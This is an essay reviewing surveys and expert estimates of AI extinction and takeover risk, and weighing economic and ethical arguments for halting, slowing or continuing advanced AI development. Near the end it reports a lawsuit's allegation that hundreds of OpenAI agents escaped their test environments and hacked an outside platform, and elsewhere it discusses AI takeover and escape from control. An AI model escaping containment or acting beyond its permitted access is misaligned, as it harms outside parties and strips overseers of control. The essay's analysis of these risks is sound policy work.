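Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they invited everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people took part. Each respondent received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

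| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. None of the figures is an estimate of extinction alone, since respondents could have been thinking mainly of disempowerment.

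The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one of the questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the gap shows how much a few words can matter. Grace and colleagues found a larger effect when they asked about progress. Respondents expected an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect an even chance of machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events.

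Only 15% of the researchers who received the invitation responded. Grace and colleagues described the survey vaguely so that it would not attract mainly worried people, and found no sign of a large bias. Still, if the other 85% would have given an average of 5%, the average for everyone would be

0.15 × 16.2% + 0.85 × 5% ≈ 6.7%,

less than half the published mean.

AI researchers also have a poor record of predicting AI. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than three years. This mistake makes their forecasts of timing less credible, but it is little evidence about whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

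Researchers may have become more worried since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents thought slower progress would be best for humanity, and 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differ, so part of the change may come from the wording, and respondents were not asked for a probability in either one.

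Estimates can depend even more on who answers than on how researchers ask. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending a Harvard event on the subject, using almost the same question as Grace and colleagues. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers'. People who are already worried about extinction are more likely to attend such an event. But AI had also advanced since 2023, and the Harvard question specified "unimpeded" development, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

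*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI researchers' question. The answers are not independent, because developers train the models on much of the same text, including people's published estimates. The result may therefore mostly reflect what people have written.

### A tournament between experts and forecasters

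In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys by having participants debate their forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts over four months, alone and in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, few participants changed their minds, and a later study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview. Although the tournament was designed for debate, one participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters, said their group hardly argued.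 This makes the tournament weaker evidence that debate can't settle the question.

Some of its shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

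| AI result | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

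These results don't show that the experts are more likely than the superforecasters to be right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. On the price of green hydrogen in 2024, for example, the experts were further off. They expected it to fall to $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

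Underestimating the speed of AI progress can explain only part of the superforecasters' optimism. Good Judgment's panel gave human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. Assuming that it did, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. If they became certain that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their overall estimate could therefore rise by a factor of at most

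100% ÷ 40% = 2.5.

In the tournament, the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. If the tournament's superforecasters reasoned as the panel did, most of the gap comes from the superforecasters being more confident that people would correct dangerous systems in time. Benchmark scores don't directly measure whether people would do so, though faster progress would leave them less time.

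More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Even if the experts prove clearly more accurate, that would mainly be evidence about how fast AI develops.

### What individual experts say

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of the chance of "doom" that range from below 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (Yampolskiy), and notes that people use the word for different outcomes. Both extremes need far stronger evidence than anyone has. Yampolskiy would have to be almost certain of every necessary step in the argument for doom, and LeCun would have to be almost certain that at least one step fails.

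Several people who work on AI safety gave high estimates in the autumn of 2026. In September, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects two other estimates. The most discussed estimates of November came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 10% within a year (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026) and near 50% within three years (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

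| Person | Event | Period | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | 10 years | None given | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None given | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | 1 year | None given | About 10% |
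| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | 3 years | AI companies fail to act | Near 50% |

Averaging these figures makes no sense because they are answers to different questions. Christiano was talking about takeover, not extinction. He defined takeover in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto as a situation in which AI systems make the important decisions on Earth and nobody can stop them (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, which could still fall short of extinction.

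His two figures also imply that the danger will grow. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the chance of a takeover within three years would be

1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 27%.

For it to reach 50%, the risk in each of the second and third years would have to be about 25%. This fits his view of how fast AI may improve. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year without a slowdown.

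According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that people don't know how to keep it under control. A person can agree with both claims without expecting extinction.

These people know the technology well, and Christiano and Hinton have little obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers. Their warnings are good evidence that informed people take the risk seriously. But Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, rightly objects that a figure such as Hubinger's 10% sounds like a measurement, though no data support it. People also choose to work on AI safety because they are worried, and they learn from one another, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached their views separately.

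### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's feeling is not one. A good record on other questions doesn't fill the gap, because it can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives less than 1%. That person would call a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times likelier than it is. Under a common scoring rule, which uses the same −log *p* as a language model's training error, telling the two apart would take on the order of

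1 ÷ 0.01<sup>4</sup> = 100 million forecasts.

The rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so someone who is unsure has a reason to choose a number at the high end.

People can also misunderstand the probabilities they give. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They conclude that governments should choose policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They think restrictions would probably increase the risk.

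One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Carlsmith similarly argues that people's actions often amount to bets about the future even when they make no forecast. A government that allows development to continue is treating the risk as low enough to accept, whether or not it has written down a number. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities let others check who has been right about AI progress. Such checks are possible for predictions of the next few years, but not for extinction.

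Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has good grounds for preferring an estimate of 3% to one of 5%, or perhaps even 1% to 10%. But officials don't always need that much precision. They can ask how likely extinction would have to be for a particular measure to be worth its cost, then judge whether the risk could plausibly be that high. A cheap measure might be worthwhile at one chance in a thousand, while a very expensive one might need much stronger evidence.

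## Whether the risks justify not building human-level AI

Suppose officials believed that advanced AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction. That wouldn't settle whether to stop it, just as a 5% risk of death doesn't settle whether a patient should have an operation. To get from a risk to a reason not to build something, people usually rely on four further premises:

1. The benefits are not large enough to outweigh the risk.
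2. No alternative, such as building it later or more carefully, would keep most of the benefits with much less risk.
3. Imposing the risk would be unfair to people who have not agreed to it.
4. A decision not to build it would actually prevent it.

Most calls for a halt are about superintelligence, not human-level AI. The distinction may matter little in practice, since human-level AI could help build superintelligence.

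### How much risk economic growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) modelled the trade-off between growth and extinction. In the model, society makes a single choice about using advanced AI, which either raises income growth from 2% to 10% a year or kills everyone at once. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

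Jones starts from estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. In one version of the model, if today's income is 1, a year lived with income *c* is worth

7 − 1 ÷ *c*.

A year of life is worth 6 today, 6.5 if income doubles and 6.75 if it doubles again, but never more than 7. Using AI therefore risks losing 6 to gain at most 1.

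Jones adds up all future years, counting each as worth 2% less than the one before. Half of that is for impatience and half for the yearly chance of dying. The totals are

without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7.

The gamble is worthwhile if (1 − risk) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is about 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the total with AI becomes

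7 ÷ 0.015 − 1 ÷ (0.015 + 0.10) ≈ 458,

and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Longer lives make such a difference because they add whole years, whose value does not shrink as people get richer.

| What each doubling of income adds | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite income at once | Infinite income and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About as much as the last doubling | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
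| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing because it implies accepting almost any risk for enough money. In the lower rows, even infinite income would not justify a 10% risk. The median AI researcher estimates a 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, which is close to the limit in the middle row. The case for building AI therefore depends heavily on whether it would lengthen lives.

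In the model, the death rate never improves without advanced AI. If ordinary medicine or specialised AI could also lengthen lives, less of the benefit would depend on building advanced AI, and the acceptable risk would be lower. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing is best in some cases.

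### Bostrom on the cost of delay

Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, now emphasises what people would lose by waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for ageing and disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building superintelligence now would therefore lengthen the average life if

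(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would give people 1,400 years of remaining life. If it gave them 60 years, compared with 40 without it, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. Bostrom also accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although the calculation treats that as a fair bet.

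The 97% figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom's more useful calculation is about when to build it. Safety research lowers the risk while people wait, but some of them die waiting. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 19%.

Here 0.025 and 0.0007 are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and 0.105 is the rate of safety progress. At that point another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die when they could have been saved. The wait is about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, eight months if it starts at 20%, and zero if it starts at 10%.

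Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends developing the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full release. He also warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects.

### Future generations, consent and irreversibility

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive now. Including future generations can reverse the result. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a delay of 100 years is only 0.01% of that time, so it would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003. Philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist lose anything, but many parents would still care about this future. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that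 people alive now also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying.

Jones found an exception to the argument from future generations. If AI permanently halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations live longer too. But this holds only if nobody ever finds another way to lengthen lives, which is hard to believe over many generations.

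Surgery is a poor comparison when it comes to consent, because a patient risks only their own life, while an AI company would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who would refuse. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. Binder (2021) argues in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that it is rational for selfish developers to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, even if they value their own survival.

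People with incurable diseases have not consented to a delay either, and no policy could get everyone's agreement. The lack of consent is therefore a weak argument for never building advanced AI, but a strong one for letting public institutions decide instead of companies, especially since most Americans want development to slow down.

Extinction also can't be undone, whereas a later government can lift a mistaken ban on AI. Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Both mean 800 million expected deaths, but in the second case 7.2 billion people survive and can rebuild. Bostrom replies that a temporary ban could become permanent. That is possible, but people could still repeal it. Irreversibility is a good reason to wait for as long as waiting makes AI safer, though each year of waiting also causes deaths, which are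 irreversible too.

### Whether someone else would build it anyway

People who oppose a halt often argue that if one developer stops, another will build the same thing. This is mostly true when only one company stops. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A halt by one company would probably delay human-level AI by months at most, and a halt in the United States alone might not delay it much longer.

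The argument that others would build human-level AI anyway doesn't work against a halt that covers everyone. Each of five companies can truthfully say that the other four would carry on, even if all five would stop under a shared rule. The argument also depends on the danger. Getting there first is valuable if the worry is that a hostile state will use AI to dominate others, but worthless if superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it. A government that believed the second would have its own reason to stop.

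An agreement would still need enforcement. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme. The most advanced AI needs huge data centres, which are easier to find than a laboratory. Bostrom suggests that inspectors could check that the largest ones are idle. But better methods could eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, so an agreement might delay human-level AI for years but not permanently.

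Some developers say they should build advanced AI because they will be more careful than their rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can set a standard that others copy, partly because researchers want to work for responsible employers. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and Amodei is not a neutral judge because he runs an AI company.

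### Different remedies for different objections

The brain objection needs no remedy. The other three call for different measures, and only the extinction objection leads directly to a halt.

| Objection | Main remedies | Why they might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Taxes on AI's gains, public jobs, income support | Governments may not share the gains |
| Danger | Safeguards, limits on access, outside testing | Attackers can avoid safeguards or use open-weight models |
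| Extinction | A pause, a ban, or proof of safety before each step | Some countries may refuse or cheat |

Even large job losses leave society with more output, which a government could tax. If it paid $50,000 a year to each of the 10 million people whom economists expect to lose work in a scenario of rapid AI progress, the cost would be

10 million × $50,000 = $500 billion,

less than 2% of what the US economy produces in a year. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that existing kinds of welfare programme can do the job, since most countries already support many people who don't work.

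In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) replies that income is not enough. Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wrote in November that governments should aim for full employment instead of sending everyone an equal "AI dividend". Work gives people purpose, and employers have to offer better pay when workers are scarce. According to Irwin and Brown, the plan would use revenue from AI to create jobs in areas such as caregiving, education and public services. Sperling cites evidence that people who joined a New Deal jobs programme in the 1930s lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. Part of that benefit may have come from experience that later employers wanted, and human-level AI could make such experience less valuable. But a government can pay people to care for the elderly even if machines are cheaper. Job loss is therefore a weak reason to give up AI's gains, though it is a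 good reason to plan for sharing them.

Misuse calls for narrower measures. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, and that let the government block dangerous models. A developer can also withhold one ability, such as advanced hacking, from most customers while still offering help with medicine. These measures are much less promising for a superintelligence that could escape its developers' control.

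### Attempts to halt or slow AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Hinton was among the signers. The statement does not oppose AI in general.

Four nonprofits went further on 12 November 2026, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to stop them developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked an outside platform. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits argue that developing human-level AI or superintelligence is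 itself unlawful under California's unfair competition law. No court had ruled on this by 13 November. Meanwhile, four subscribers have accused several of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to Tanaka's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (2026).

Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

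Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait in place while AI automates more and more research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 day wait Amodei proposes for the whole industry would delay it by about two months. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that restricting how companies use AI in research matters more than starting one training run late.

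OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, writes that companies would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but it also says that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative. The proposal will have little effect unless companies agree on how to measure AI ability and someone can enforce the limits.

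### Stopping, slowing or going ahead

Lifland makes a strong case for stopping. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably safe, and learning how may take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. The United States should therefore pause AI research now, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. The plan's main weakness is that it relies on an agreement that doesn't exist, though this fallback limits the damage if none is reached.

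Amodei prefers slowing down, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. A slowdown gives developers time to test their systems while still giving the public new medicines and other benefits. It also makes sense for someone who is very unsure how likely extinction is. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work will make AI turn out well. A one-year slowdown won't be enough if making AI safe takes ten years of research.

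The best argument for going ahead is that delay also harms people. People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from rapid progress and the least time to wait, and a pause could leave the most advanced AI to less careful developers. This argument is convincing if the risk is very small or if waiting would hardly reduce it. Otherwise, a pause before release is often the best choice even in Bostrom's model, which leaves out future generations.

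The evidence supports slowing down and preparing for a halt that countries can verify more than it supports full speed or a permanent ban. A permanent ban would be justified only if no amount of research could make advanced AI safe enough. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.
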